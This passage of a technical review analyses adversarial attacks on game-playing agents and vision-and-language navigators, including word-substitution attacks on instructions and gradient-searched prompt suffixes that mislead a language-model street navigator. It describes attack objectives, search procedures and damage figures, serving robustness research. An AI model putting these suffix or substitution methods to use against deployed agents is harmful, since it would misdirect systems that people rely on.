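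Lin, Hong and colleagues had earlier built an attack on game-playing agents that needs only an image of the desired end state, not an example of the desired behaviour. A network trained on game video predicts what the screen will show after a given series of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, and samples again around those. It then perturbs the agent's view so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the new screen. In three of five games, this brought the agent to the target more than 70% of the time when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. It worked less well in the two games with several randomly moving enemies, because the video predictions were less accurate.

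### Choosing when to attack

The same paper offers a rule for finding decisive steps. It measures how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst,

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

and attacks only when c exceeds a threshold. In Pong, the agent has no strong preference while the ball is far from its paddle, but a very strong one as the ball arrives. At the chosen steps, the attacker pushes the agent towards its least preferred action. Across the five games, attacking 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

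The rule assumes that a confident choice is an important one. That is plausible in Pong, where the opponent scores as soon as the agent misses the ball. A navigator may be just as confident at the start of a corridor, where a wrong turn is easy to notice and reverse.

### A three-step route

In an invented episode, the instruction is "Take the left door, follow the corridor and stop in the study." The route is three 3-metre moves followed by a stop. The attacker can change one word, for one step only, and has two candidate edits.

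At step 1, edit A changes the navigator's probabilities from 0.90 to 0.45 for the left door, from 0.07 to 0.50 for the right door, and from 0.03 to 0.05 for stopping. The navigator goes through the right door into a pantry, turns back and completes the route.

Edit B changes the navigator's probabilities at step 3, where the corridor leads to the study and a bedroom. The probability of entering the study falls from 0.80 to 0.40, the probability of entering the bedroom rises from 0.15 to 0.55, and the probability of stopping stays at 0.05. The navigator enters the bedroom and stops there.

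| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the correct action's probability | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Rise in cross-entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Preference score c before the edit | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Final distance to the goal | 0 m | 6 m |
| SPL | 0.60 | 0 |

An attacker who chooses the edit that causes the larger drop in probability picks A, but the navigator still reaches the study. The KL divergence is also larger for A, and the timing rule selects step 1 over step 3. Cross-entropy can't separate the edits because both halve the correct action's probability. Only the outcome measures identify B as the harmful edit. A good critic would also rank B higher if it had learned that this navigator usually finds its way back from the pantry.

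Outcome measures have a weakness too, because they miss edits that almost change the navigator's choice. Suppose a third edit lowers the study's probability from 0.80 to 0.50 and raises the bedroom's to 0.45. The navigator still enters the study, so no outcome measure registers the edit's effect. The step-level scores show that one more small change might be enough to send it to the bedroom. Li and Jiang use both kinds of score for this reason.

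### Which surrogates need no ground truth?

The table lists what each surrogate needs to guide the search on a navigator.

| Surrogate | What the attacker must observe | Ground truth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy against a pseudo-label | Probability of the preferred action | None |
| KL divergence | Probabilities of all actions | None |
| Timing rule | Probabilities of all actions | None |
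| The victim's own critic | The critic's estimates | None during the attack, though the critic learned from rewards |
| A critic the attacker trains | Actions and rewards during runs | Usually the goal |
| Negated reward | Rewards during practice runs | Usually the goal |
| Closeness to a chosen behaviour | The victim's actions or position | The attacker's own target, but not the true goal |

Pseudo-labels, divergence and the timing rule are therefore the only entries that never need ground truth, and all three need action probabilities. An attacker who sees only the chosen moves can still check whether an edit changes a move, but can't tell whether an edit that failed came close.

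These three surrogates also can't confirm that the attack worked. In the example, Edit A changes the navigator's usual action, but the run still succeeds. An attacker who doesn't know the goal could compare where the navigator stops under attack with where it stops in one normal run. That would correctly reject A and accept B, but if the normal run had failed, a new stopping point might be an improvement. Measuring a success rate requires the true goals, regardless of which objective guided the search.

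### Which surrogates do the most damage?

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, compared these surrogates and added an attack called PA-AD. They argue that step-by-step attacks are short-sighted, because blocking the agent's best action now may do less damage than leading it towards a trap several steps ahead. In PA-AD, a component called the director learns from the negated reward which way to push the agent's choice of action, and another, called the actor, uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation that pushes it that way. The director's task is much easier to learn because it chooses among a few actions instead of thousands of pixel values.

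The table gives the average scores of DQN agents on seven Atari games, with the same perturbation limit for every attack on a given game. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Game | No attack | Pseudo-label | KL divergence | Victim's critic | Negated reward, pixels chosen directly | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 53 | 95 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 15 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
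| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 36,074 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 22 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 3,820 | 5,718 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 819 | 869 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 30 | 130 | 88 | 202 | 0 |

The simple pseudo-label did more damage than KL divergence in all seven games, and more than the victim's critic in six. The attacker trained directly on the negated reward did almost no damage in most games, even though it had the right objective. It had to learn a value for every pixel, and it did not find a good strategy in the training time PA-AD needed.

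The results differed on simulated walking bodies, where the agent observes 11 to 111 numbers instead of an image. All columns but the last come from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments. Sun and colleagues added the last column in the same setting.

| Body | No attack | Random noise | Critic-based attack | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Negated reward | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
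| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

With so few inputs to perturb, attackers that learned from the victim's reward did more damage than the one that only maximised the change in action. The older critic-based attack was sometimes weaker than random noise. Robust Sarsa reduced HalfCheetah and Ant to small positive scores by making them nearly stop, while the negated-reward attacker made them move backwards. Tuning may explain part of the gap, because Zhang and colleagues tried several settings for Robust Sarsa and for their own attacker and reported the most damaging result for each.

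A weak surrogate can also make an agent look safer than it is. One Ant agent was trained to keep its actions steady under perturbation. It scored 4,292 without an attack and 4,662 under the action-difference attack, so a tester using only that attack would have found no weakness. The negated-reward attacker lowered its score to 2,511, and PA-AD to −1,296.

These experiments used small numerical changes to observations, so they don't show how much a changed word would harm a navigator's performance. They do suggest that an attacker needs an objective tied to the outcome and a search problem small enough to solve. PA-AD's division of labour looks well suited to navigation, where a typical viewpoint offers only about five actions, including stop. The director could learn which wrong neighbouring viewpoint leads to errors that the navigator doesn't recover from, and a separate search could then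 look for a word change that sends the navigator there.

Recent work on reinforcement learning still uses the older surrogates. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) defines the attacker's aim as the largest deviation from the victim's original action, usually measured by squared error or cross-entropy. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a new attack with random noise, maximal action difference and two critic-based attacks. One critic-based attack maximises the predicted safety cost, a separate measure of harm that the agents should keep low, and the other maximises the predicted reward. According to the paper, maximising action difference can strongly disturb an agent without targeting the safety cost. This distinction also matters for navigators, because a metric that measures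 only whether a robot reached the right room counts the run as a success even if the robot crossed a room it was told to avoid.

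## How well does a learned word-substitution attack work on navigators?

DR-Attacker (Dynamic Reinforced Instruction Attacker) is a neural network that swaps one word of a navigator's instruction at every step of a run. Lin and colleagues presented it in 2021 and describe it as the first adversarial attack on the language instructions of navigation tasks. They built it mainly to generate hard training examples for navigators. It learns by reinforcement learning, with the victim's reward reversed, so its objective depends on where the victim goes. Although it has an easy search, usually among only a few dozen swaps, it hardly affected navigation on R2R. On NDH, the dialogue task, it halved the navigator's progress in unfamiliar buildings, but swapping the same kinds of words at random did almost as much harm.

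### How DR-Attacker picks a word

The victim follows the EnvDrop design, with one LSTM that reads the instruction and another that chooses the moves. Before a run, DR-Attacker compares the instruction with a list of words for objects and places, such as "door" and "bathroom", and it can attack only the words that match. Lin and colleagues chose these words because they consider them the most informative for navigation, and they excluded direction words such as "left".

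DR-Attacker always replaces a word with another matching word from the same instruction. "Go through the door" might become "go through the table", which is still grammatical. An instruction with n attackable words has n(n − 1) possible swaps. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (*Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, 2021) found that nouns make up 19.8% of the words in R2R's unseen validation set, or about six per instruction. If DR-Attacker's list covers most of those nouns, there are about 30 possible swaps per instruction.

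At each step, it gives every attackable word an importance b and every possible replacement an impact m. In simplified notation,

$$b_j = \operatorname{softmax}_j(w_j \cdot v), \qquad m_{jk} = \operatorname{softmax}_k(w_j \cdot c_k)$$

Here wⱼ, v and cₖ are lists of numbers that represent word j, the current view and replacement k. Training adjusts how the network computes them, so that harmful swaps come to score highly. The probability of replacing word j with word k is

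$$p_{jk} = \operatorname{softmax}_{jk}(b_j \times m_{jk})$$

PWWS combines the same two quantities but measures them by querying the victim, whereas DR-Attacker predicts them from what it learned in training.

In an invented example, the instruction is "Walk down the hallway, go through the door and stop by the table", and the navigator has reached the end of the hallway:

| Swap | Importance | Impact | Product | Final probability |
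|---|---|---|---|---|
| hallway → door | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 15.1% |
| hallway → table | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 | 16.7% |
| door → hallway | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.260 | 18.2% |
| door → table | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.390 | 20.7% |
| table → hallway | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 14.7% |
| table → door | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 14.7% |

DR-Attacker makes the swap with the highest score, so the navigator reads "go through the table".

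The products already add up to one, so the final softmax only flattens them. With 30 possible swaps, the formula as printed can't give any swap a probability above 8.6%, compared with 3.3% for a uniformly random choice. This makes no difference when the attacker takes the top-scoring swap, but during training this kind of learner normally samples its actions from the probabilities. If the code follows the printed formula, DR-Attacker trained on almost random swaps, which may have slowed its learning.

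The formula for impact also leaves out the current view, so the preferred replacement for a given word stays the same for the whole run. Only the choice of which word to attack depends on the navigator's location. In the runs that Lin and colleagues illustrate, DR-Attacker typically picks a word for something in view and replaces it with a word for something that is not there. It can make mistakes when several things named in the instruction are in view, such as a bedroom and its door.

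Each swap starts from the original instruction, so the navigator never receives more than one wrong word at a time. But its LSTM carries memory from step to step, so an earlier wrong word can still influence a later move. An attacker would need to control the instruction throughout the run, since a person who types the directions once can make only a fixed edit.

### What the reward pays for

At the end of a run, DR-Attacker receives −3 if the victim stops within a set distance of the goal and 3 otherwise. At every earlier step, it receives −1 if the victim moved closer to the goal and 1 otherwise. The table shows the total reward for three possible runs of a route that should take five moves, ignoring the discount on later rewards.

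| What the victim does | Rewards for moves | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes five moves towards the goal and stops there | −5 | −3 | −8 |
| Makes four moves towards the goal and stops just outside the set distance | −4 | 3 | −1 |
| Makes five moves away from the goal and stops | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The rewards for moves can outweigh the final reward. This gives the attacker useful feedback before the run ends and favours edits that send the victim far away over edits that make it stop slightly short. In effect, DR-Attacker optimises something closer to goal progress than to success rate.

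It learns by an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses the swaps and another, the critic, estimates the total reward still to come. After each run, the method compares the reward that followed a swap with the critic's estimate:

$$A_t = R_t - V(s_t)$$

Rₜ is the discounted reward from step t onwards, and V(sₜ) is the critic's estimate of that reward from the view at that step. Training makes that swap more likely in similar situations if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. A further term rewards variety, to keep the attacker from converging too early on one kind of swap. The victim's parameters stay fixed while the attacker learns. Lin and colleagues trained the attacker for 10,000 iterations on R2R and 1,000 on NDH.

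### In what sense is it unsupervised?

Lin and colleagues call their attack, DR-Attacker, unsupervised. They contrast it with an earlier attack on agents that explore a scene to answer questions. That attack used the correct answers to guide changes to objects in the scene. DR-Attacker has no such labels, but both its final reward and its rewards for single moves depend on the true goal.

The attacker requires the goal location only during training, to compute rewards. Once trained, it can substitute words in a new instruction without being given the route's endpoint. Lin and colleagues tested it this way on validation instructions, including some for buildings outside the training data. Someone with annotated routes through a few buildings could therefore train an attacker and use it in other buildings.

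DR-Attacker needs access to the navigator's internal state, though not its gradients. It summarizes the current view as a weighted average of 36 camera images, and the navigator's memory determines the weights. An outsider who sees only images and moves could not run the attack as described.

### Almost no effect on R2R

Lin and colleagues attacked a navigator they had trained on R2R's instructions plus machine-written ones. "Seen" buildings are those that also appear in the training data.

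| | Seen, no attack | Seen, attacked | Unseen, no attack | Unseen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 58.7% | 57.3% | 48.0% | 46.6% |
| SPL | 56% | 55% | 45% | 43% |
| NE | 4.37 m | 4.55 m | 5.43 m | 5.62 m |

In unseen buildings, the navigator lost fewer than 3% of its successes and stopped, on average, only 19 centimetres further from the goal, though the paper calls the drop in performance significant.

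The drop may be partly chance. A fall of 1.4 points on val-unseen is about 33 of 2,349 episodes. Some failed episodes probably became successes under attack, because a wrong word can happen to steer a lost navigator back on course. If the swaps changed the outcome of more than about 280 episodes, counting both gains and losses, a standard test for paired results would not distinguish a net loss of 33 from zero. Lin and colleagues don't report how many outcomes changed.

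The navigator does use the instruction. When Zhu and colleagues masked every noun in R2R's val-unseen instructions, EnvDrop's success rate fell by about 18 points, a relative drop of 36%. With six nouns per instruction, that averages three points per noun, about twice the effect of DR-Attacker's swaps. An attack limited to one word probably does less damage than that average, because the other five nouns and the direction words still describe the route.

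### Large losses on NDH

The text in NDH is a conversation, and DR-Attacker changes words only in the last answer, which usually contains the directions for the next stretch. Lin and colleagues varied how much of the conversation the navigator received. The values are goal progress in metres.

| Text the navigator received | Seen, no attack | Seen, attacked | Unseen, no attack | Unseen, attacked |
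|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer | 7.55 | 5.30 | 3.88 | 1.95 |
| Last question and answer | 7.15 | 5.88 | 3.95 | 2.51 |
| Whole conversation | 7.35 | 5.85 | 3.72 | 2.29 |

When the navigator had only the last answer, the attack cut its progress by 30% in seen buildings and 50% in unseen ones. When it had the whole conversation, the attack cut its progress by 20% and 38%, respectively.

These navigators had "mixed" supervision. CVDN contains two routes for each conversation: the best route, which the guide could see, and the route the human walker took. Researchers can train a navigator to imitate either route or a mixture of the two. DR-Attacker harmed all three kinds of navigator. When navigators received only the last answer, the attack cut goal progress in unseen buildings from 3.28 to 1.50 metres for those trained on the guide's route, and from 4.06 to 2.38 metres for those trained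 on the walker's route.

### Do simpler attacks do less damage?

Lin and colleagues compared DR-Attacker with four other ways of choosing a swap. The random attack picks both the word and its replacement by chance at every step. The static attack uses the trained DR-Attacker's first swap for the whole run. A third attack targets the word with the highest attention weight. The navigator computes these weights at each step, and they determine how much each word influences its next move.

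The fourth is an adaptation of PWWS that uses the navigator's original action as a pseudo-label in place of the correct class. At each step, Lin and colleagues changed the word with the largest effect on that action's probability. The description doesn't specify whether this version still takes synonyms from WordNet or, like DR-Attacker, takes its replacements from the instruction.

| Attack | What the attacker must observe during a run | Is the true goal needed? |
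|---|---|---|
| Random | The instruction | No |
| Static | The navigator's summary of the first view | During training |
| Adapted PWWS | Action probabilities for edited instructions | No |
| Attention | The navigator's attention weights | No |
| DR-Attacker | The navigator's summary of every view | During training |

In the results below, the navigator received only the last answer. The first two columns of numbers give its goal progress under mixed supervision. The last two give the average loss across all three kinds of supervision, calculated from the values Lin and colleagues report.

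| Attack | Progress, seen | Progress, unseen | Average loss, seen | Average loss, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.55 m | 3.88 m | – | – |
| Random | 5.66 m | 2.15 m | 1.45 m | 1.63 m |
| Static | 5.48 m | 2.23 m | 1.67 m | 1.55 m |
| Adapted PWWS | 5.44 m | 2.10 m | 1.64 m | 1.63 m |
| Attention | 5.35 m | 1.89 m | 1.83 m | 1.78 m |
| DR-Attacker | 5.30 m | 1.95 m | 1.85 m | 1.80 m |

Under mixed supervision, random swaps did 84% as much damage as DR-Attacker in seen buildings and 90% as much in unseen ones. DR-Attacker was the strongest attack in four of the six comparisons. The attention attack was slightly stronger in unseen buildings under mixed supervision, and it was also stronger in seen buildings when the navigator had learned from the walker's route.

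On average, the attention attack did 99% as much damage as DR-Attacker, although it needed no training and no knowledge of the goal. Using ground truth in its reward therefore gave DR-Attacker almost no advantage over a rule that anyone with access to the navigator's internals could apply. Adapted PWWS did slightly better than random swaps in seen buildings, but the average losses were the same in unseen ones.

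The static attack matters most for a realistic attacker because it needs only one edit before the run. It did about 90% of DR-Attacker's damage in seen buildings and 86% in unseen ones. Choosing a new word at every step, which Lin and colleagues present as a main advantage of their method, added 0.2 to 0.25 metres to the average loss.

Even these small differences are uncertain. Lin and colleagues report one value per setting, without error bars or repeated training runs. Reinforcement learning results often vary with the random seed, and so do the results of an attack that picks words at random. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, averaged five runs for every experiment that involved random masking. The gap between DR-Attacker and the attention attack is too small to rank them. DR-Attacker's advantage over random swaps is somewhat more certain because it appears in all six comparisons, but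 those comparisons share the same buildings and conversations, so they are not independent.

For R2R, Lin and colleagues show the five-way comparison only as a chart and say that DR-Attacker was strongest on most measures. DR-Attacker changed the success rate there by 1.4 points, which left little room for differences between the attacks.

### Why does the objective matter so little?

Guided word substitution was barely better than random substitution against navigators. The same kind of guidance helped much more when Ren and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier, where their guided method, PWWS, did far more damage than random synonyms.

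The small number of possible swaps probably explains much of this. An attacker on a text classifier may have dozens of replacements for each word in a long review, many of which probably have little effect. An NDH answer with three attackable words allows only six swaps, and each one puts a wrong landmark into a short set of directions. A random attacker also gets a new try at every step, so over five steps it has an 87% chance of changing any given one of the three words at least once. Lin and colleagues' restrictions on swaps had therefore removed most of the useless options before any objective was applied.

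Lin and colleagues included no attack on randomly chosen words of every type, so the comparison can't establish that choosing the right type of word accounts for most of the attack's effect. Zhu and colleagues ran that kind of control, but masked words instead of swapping them. They compared masking all the nouns, or all the direction words, with masking the same number of random words. The table shows the share of successes lost on R2R by three navigators, the second and third of which are transformers.

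| Masked words | EnvDrop | VLN↻BERT | PREVALENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nouns | 36% | 21% | 20% |
| As many random words | 31% | 8% | 8% |
| All direction words | 23% | 15% | 11% |
| As many random words | 11% | 4% | 3% |

Masking nouns hurt EnvDrop, the design that DR-Attacker attacks, only slightly more than masking random words did, so a large part of the harm may come just from disturbing the text. For the two transformers, masking nouns did more than twice as much harm as masking random words. Zhu and colleagues also found that giving a transformer the wrong noun hurt it more than masking the noun, and took this as a sign that transformers connect nouns with visual input more reliably. Which words are replaced might therefore matter more in an attack on a newer navigator.

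Direction words look like the better target even for EnvDrop. R2R instructions average only about two direction words and about six nouns, yet masking the direction words prevented nearly two-thirds as many successes as masking the nouns, or about 1.7 times as many per word.

Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024) tested single wrong words directly in *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*. Their navigator, BEVBert, builds a map as it goes, and in these tests it moved through continuous space instead of jumping between viewpoints. To imitate human mistakes, they replaced a direction word with its opposite, such as "left" with "right", an object with another often found in the same room, or a room with one that is often next door. They chose these errors without a search or an attack objective, and each error stayed in the instruction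 for the whole run.

| Errors in the instruction | Relative fall in SR |
|---|---|
| One direction | 18.6% |
| One object | 8.5% |
| One room | 6.7% |
| One object and one room | 11.5% |
| One of each | 30.6% |

A single reversed direction did more than twice as much damage as a wrong object. Even a wrong noun that was not selected for its effect reduced BEVBert's success rate by a larger proportion than DR-Attacker's selected nouns reduced its victim's on R2R, where the relative fall was 2.9% in unseen buildings. The victims and environments differ, so this does not prove that the learned attack selected poor substitutions. Taioli and colleagues suggest that directions matter less in R2R because its navigation graph builds in strong assumptions about where an agent can go. If so, the graph may also limit the damage from wrong nouns, since a navigator given a wrong noun can still move only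 to a few neighbouring viewpoints.

The best words to target also depend on the navigator. Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, found that some of the best-performing models relied only on the nouns. According to Taioli and colleagues, that study looked at models that rank complete routes, which can identify the right route by its landmarks without following any turns. Outdoor navigators rely more on direction words. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, three Touchdown navigators completed 45% to 90% fewer routes when direction words were masked, while masking nouns did less harm than masking the same number of random words. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (2022) also reports that a street navigator mostly ignored object words, even when the researchers also masked words during training. A list limited to objects and places would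 miss the direction words that street navigators depend on most.

A brute-force test could show whether the attack is weak or the navigator is robust. Each R2R instruction has about 30 possible swaps, so a researcher could run the navigator once with each fixed swap and keep the one that leaves it furthest from the goal. This would take roughly 70,000 simulated runs for all of val-unseen and would show the most damage that any single fixed swap from DR-Attacker's list can do. If the success rate fell by 15 points, the problem would be DR-Attacker's search, whereas if it fell by two, the limit would be the one-word budget or the choice of words. Testing every sequence in which the swap can change at each step is impractical, because six steps with 30 options each give 729 million sequences.

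### Why does NDH suffer more than R2R?

In unseen buildings, the attack moved the average stopping point 0.19 metres further from the goal on R2R and 1.93 metres further on NDH. Goal progress falls by one metre whenever the navigator stops one metre further from the goal, so it is directly comparable with navigation error, and the use of two metrics doesn't explain the difference.

No experiment has isolated the cause, but redundancy is the best-supported conjecture. An R2R instruction describes a whole short route, while the last answer in a conversation may be a single sentence with two or three landmarks, so one wrong word in that answer removes more of the guidance. The dialogue results fit this explanation, since the attack did less damage when the navigator also received the rest of the conversation, which DR-Attacker left unchanged. But even with the whole conversation, the navigator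 lost 38% of its progress in unseen buildings, so redundancy can't be the complete explanation.

Training may also contribute. The R2R navigator trained for 40,000 iterations on human instructions and a large number of machine-written ones. The NDH navigator trained for 5,000 iterations on 4,742 examples, so it may have learned a more fragile link between words and places.

Another reason could be that R2R's routes follow the shortest path to the goal. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier warnings that this allows navigators to exploit regularities in the routes instead of following the instructions closely. Many wrong words would not affect a navigator that relies on such shortcuts. On RxR, a related dataset with longer and less predictable routes, masking direction words reduced the successes of a navigator with EnvDrop's structure by 39%, compared with 23% for EnvDrop on R2R. However, the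 two navigators used different image features, and RxR's instructions are much longer.

### Has anyone repeated the attack on newer navigators?

Lin and colleagues published the work in a journal in 2022 and released their code, but no independent rerun of DR-Attacker seems to have appeared. In *AdvNav*, Li, Jiang and colleagues cite it as an attack on instructions, but they tested only changes to images and did not run it for comparison. No later study appears to train a word-level attacker against a recent navigator. *SABER* (2026) lets a learned attacker edit single words, but it attacks vision-language-action (VLA) models.

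Tests of ordinary changes in wording give some idea of how newer navigators would fare. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) altered instructions for three of them. ETPNav builds a map and plans over it, while NaVid and Uni-NaVid are large models that choose moves from video. One test masked unimportant words, such as "the" or adjectives that add little information about location. In others, a language model rewrote the instruction in a different style. The table shows the fall in success rate on RxR.

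| Change to the instruction | NaVid | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the unimportant words masked | 12% | 21% | 28% |
| Friendly or novice style | 13–18% | 24–27% | 26–33% |
| Professional or formal style | 22–26% | 31–36% | 37–40% |

The professional and formal versions contained many rare synonyms. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ETPNav did worst because its language component is small and it was trained on a narrow range of instruction styles. In one trial on a real robot, ETPNav failed to reach the goal with the professional version. Uni-NaVid took 55 steps to reach it, compared with 25 for the original instruction.

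None of these changes involved an objective or a search for harmful words, yet they caused far larger losses than the 1.4 points DR-Attacker achieved on R2R, and did so in navigators built on much stronger language models than EnvDrop's. However, they alter many words at once, which exceeds DR-Attacker's budget, and a rewrite can lose information as well as change the style. An attacker who may rephrase a whole instruction has far more options than one who may swap a single noun, so a good objective can help more.

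## How badly do optimised suffixes mislead navigators built on language models?

An attacker can add text after the directions instead of swapping words in them. One such attack cut a street navigator's task completion from 24.5% to 3.9%. The study didn't test random text of the same length, so it's unknown how much of that drop comes from optimising the text.

### Why there is a probability to attack again

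A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If a navigator writes its next move as a word, the probability of that word is the probability of the move. Each step is then much like text classification, with the moves as the classes.

Attackers can reuse methods designed for language models almost unchanged against navigators built on them, because these navigators choose from the same few words at every step and often run on public models. EnvDrop and HAMT also compute action probabilities, but over a list of neighbouring viewpoints that changes at every step.

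*How Secure Are Large Language Models (LLMs) for Navigation in Urban Environments?* (Wen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests such suffixes on VELMA, a street navigator that reads descriptions of landmarks. VELMA first extracts a list of landmarks from the instruction. At each panorama, an image-matching model called CLIP checks which of them are visible, and a template turns the result into a sentence. The prompt contains the task description, the instruction, all earlier observations and moves, and the current observation. The language model then outputs one of five moves: forward, left, right, turn around or stop.

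### The loss, and an error in the formula

Wen and colleagues use the same cross-entropy loss as the pseudo-label attack on Atari agents, L(x, a) = −log P(a | x), where x is the prompt. Here, though, a is the correct next action instead of the agent's own preferred one. They call their method the Navigational Prompt Suffix attack and write its objective as

$$\min_{z}\ \mathcal{L}(x \oplus z,\ a)$$

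where z is the suffix and ⊕ joins it to the prompt. This contradicts their stated aim of making the correct action less likely. The loss is small when the correct action is likely, so an attacker who minimised it would be helping the navigator.

Suppose the correct move at an intersection is left, and the attacker is comparing two suffixes. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Probability of left | Probability of forward | Loss for left | Loss for forward |
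|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 2.12 |
| Suffix A | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Suffix B | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 3.51 |

The printed formula selects suffix B, which makes the navigator more reliable. Maximising the loss instead would match the stated aim and select suffix A.

The signs are probably wrong throughout the printed method, because Wen and colleagues describe a as the action the model should predict correctly. If a instead stood for a wrong action that the attacker wanted, such as forward, the formula would work as printed, and so would the rest of the method, which also minimises the loss.

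The attacker needs the reference action at each step, or the navigator's own normal choice as a pseudo-label, to push the navigator away from the correct action, but needs neither when pushing it towards a chosen wrong action.

### How the search builds a suffix

The search starts with an initial suffix after the prompt and uses HotFlip's gradient estimates to list the most promising replacements for each token. It then picks a random subset of these replacements, runs the language model with each one and keeps the one that works best.

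The method as described does not constrain the suffix's meaning, so the suffix can be nonsense. Its position is less clear. In the equations it follows the complete prompt, after the current observation, but elsewhere Wen and colleagues describe attaching it to the instruction. Someone who only types directions could add a suffix to the instruction but not after the observation, because VELMA's software adds the observations later.

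The loss covers a single step and doesn't measure whether the navigator recovers. That weakness may matter less on long street routes than in R2R. Map2Seq's routes have 35 to 45 nodes, and VELMA makes a choice at each panorama. If a navigator must get 40 independent choices right, it completes 67% of its routes with a 99% chance at each choice, but only 13% with a 95% chance. On a five-move R2R route, the same change lowers success only from 95% to 77%. A slightly higher chance of error at each step can therefore ruin a long route, even if the attacker never identifies a decisive turn.

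### What the suffix did to VELMA

Wen and colleagues tested six versions of VELMA. Four use a general language model with two example routes in its prompt. The other two use a 7-billion-parameter Llama, an open model from Meta, further trained on the navigation dataset. VELMA-FT was trained only on correct routes, while VELMA-RBL was also trained on moves it had chosen itself.

The table gives the results on Touchdown for a suffix generated with Llama. The percentages in brackets are relative changes, recalculated from the raw values. Key-point accuracy here covers only intersections, because Wen and colleagues left out the starting and stopping points.

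| Version of VELMA | Distance to goal | Key-point accuracy | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.0 → 27.5 (+6%) | 39.6% → 24.8% (−37%) | 6.2% → 3.0% (−52%) |
| GPT-4 | 21.8 → 22.2 (+2%) | 38.7% → 17.8% (−54%) | 10.0% → 3.8% (−62%) |
| Llama | 36.7 → 38.4 (+5%) | 37.5% → 13.8% (−63%) | 1.1% → 0.4% (−64%) |
| Llama 2 | 43.0 → 45.0 (+5%) | 36.9% → 15.6% (−58%) | 1.9% → 0.5% (−74%) |
| VELMA-FT | 18.8 → 29.5 (+57%) | 53.2% → 29.9% (−44%) | 21.2% → 8.0% (−62%) |
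| VELMA-RBL | 15.6 → 28.9 (+85%) | 55.1% → 14.9% (−73%) | 24.5% → 3.9% (−84%) |

Several percentages in the paper don't match its raw values. For GPT-3.5, it reports that the distance rose by 23.87%, but the raw values rise from 26.0 to 27.5, which is about 6%. All six of its percentages for GPT-3.5 on Touchdown fit a baseline of 22.2 for distance, 49.1% for key-point accuracy and 6.8% for task completion. Wen and colleagues probably calculated them from older baseline results and didn't update them.

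The two trained navigators provide the most informative results, because they completed more than a fifth of their routes without an attack. Llama's relative loss of 64% is similar to VELMA-FT's but amounts to only seven routes in a thousand. On Map2Seq, where the trained navigators were much better before the attack, the Llama suffix cut VELMA-FT's task completion from 38.5% to 3.8% and left it 34.5 from the goal on average. Llama without that training ended 35.4 from the goal with no attack. By that measure, the suffix cancelled nearly all the benefit of training on the dataset.

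Under attack, GPT-4 chose correctly at less than half as many intersections, but on average it stopped almost as close to the goal. This is partly because it already failed 90% of its routes without the attack, and those failures dominate the average distance. If the newly failed routes had ended as far from the goal as its failures usually do, the average would have risen by about 1.4, but it rose by only 0.4. Either the new failures must have ended fairly near the goal, or the routes it failed anyway must have ended slightly closer than before.

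### Does a suffix work on other language models?

Wen and colleagues generated a second suffix with Vicuna, another open model, and tried both suffixes on most versions of VELMA. The table shows task completion.

| Version of VELMA and dataset | No attack | Llama suffix | Vicuna suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| VELMA-FT, Touchdown | 21.2% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| VELMA-FT, Map2Seq | 38.5% | 3.8% | 15.6% |
| VELMA-RBL, Touchdown | 24.5% | 3.9% | 11.2% |
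| VELMA-RBL, Map2Seq | 42.5% | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| GPT-3.5, Touchdown | 6.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-3.5, Map2Seq | 7.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The Llama suffix lowered the two trained navigators' task completion by 24.9 points on average, and the Vicuna suffix lowered it by 19.5 points, or 78% as much. Wen and colleagues call the first attack white-box and the second black-box, but they use "white-box" to mean only that the suffix came from the same family of language models as the victim. They even apply the term to the Llama suffix's use against Llama 2. The suffix came from the original Llama, whose parameters differ from those of the trained navigators, VELMA-FT and VELMA-RBL. An attacker with the trained navigator's own gradients might do more damage.

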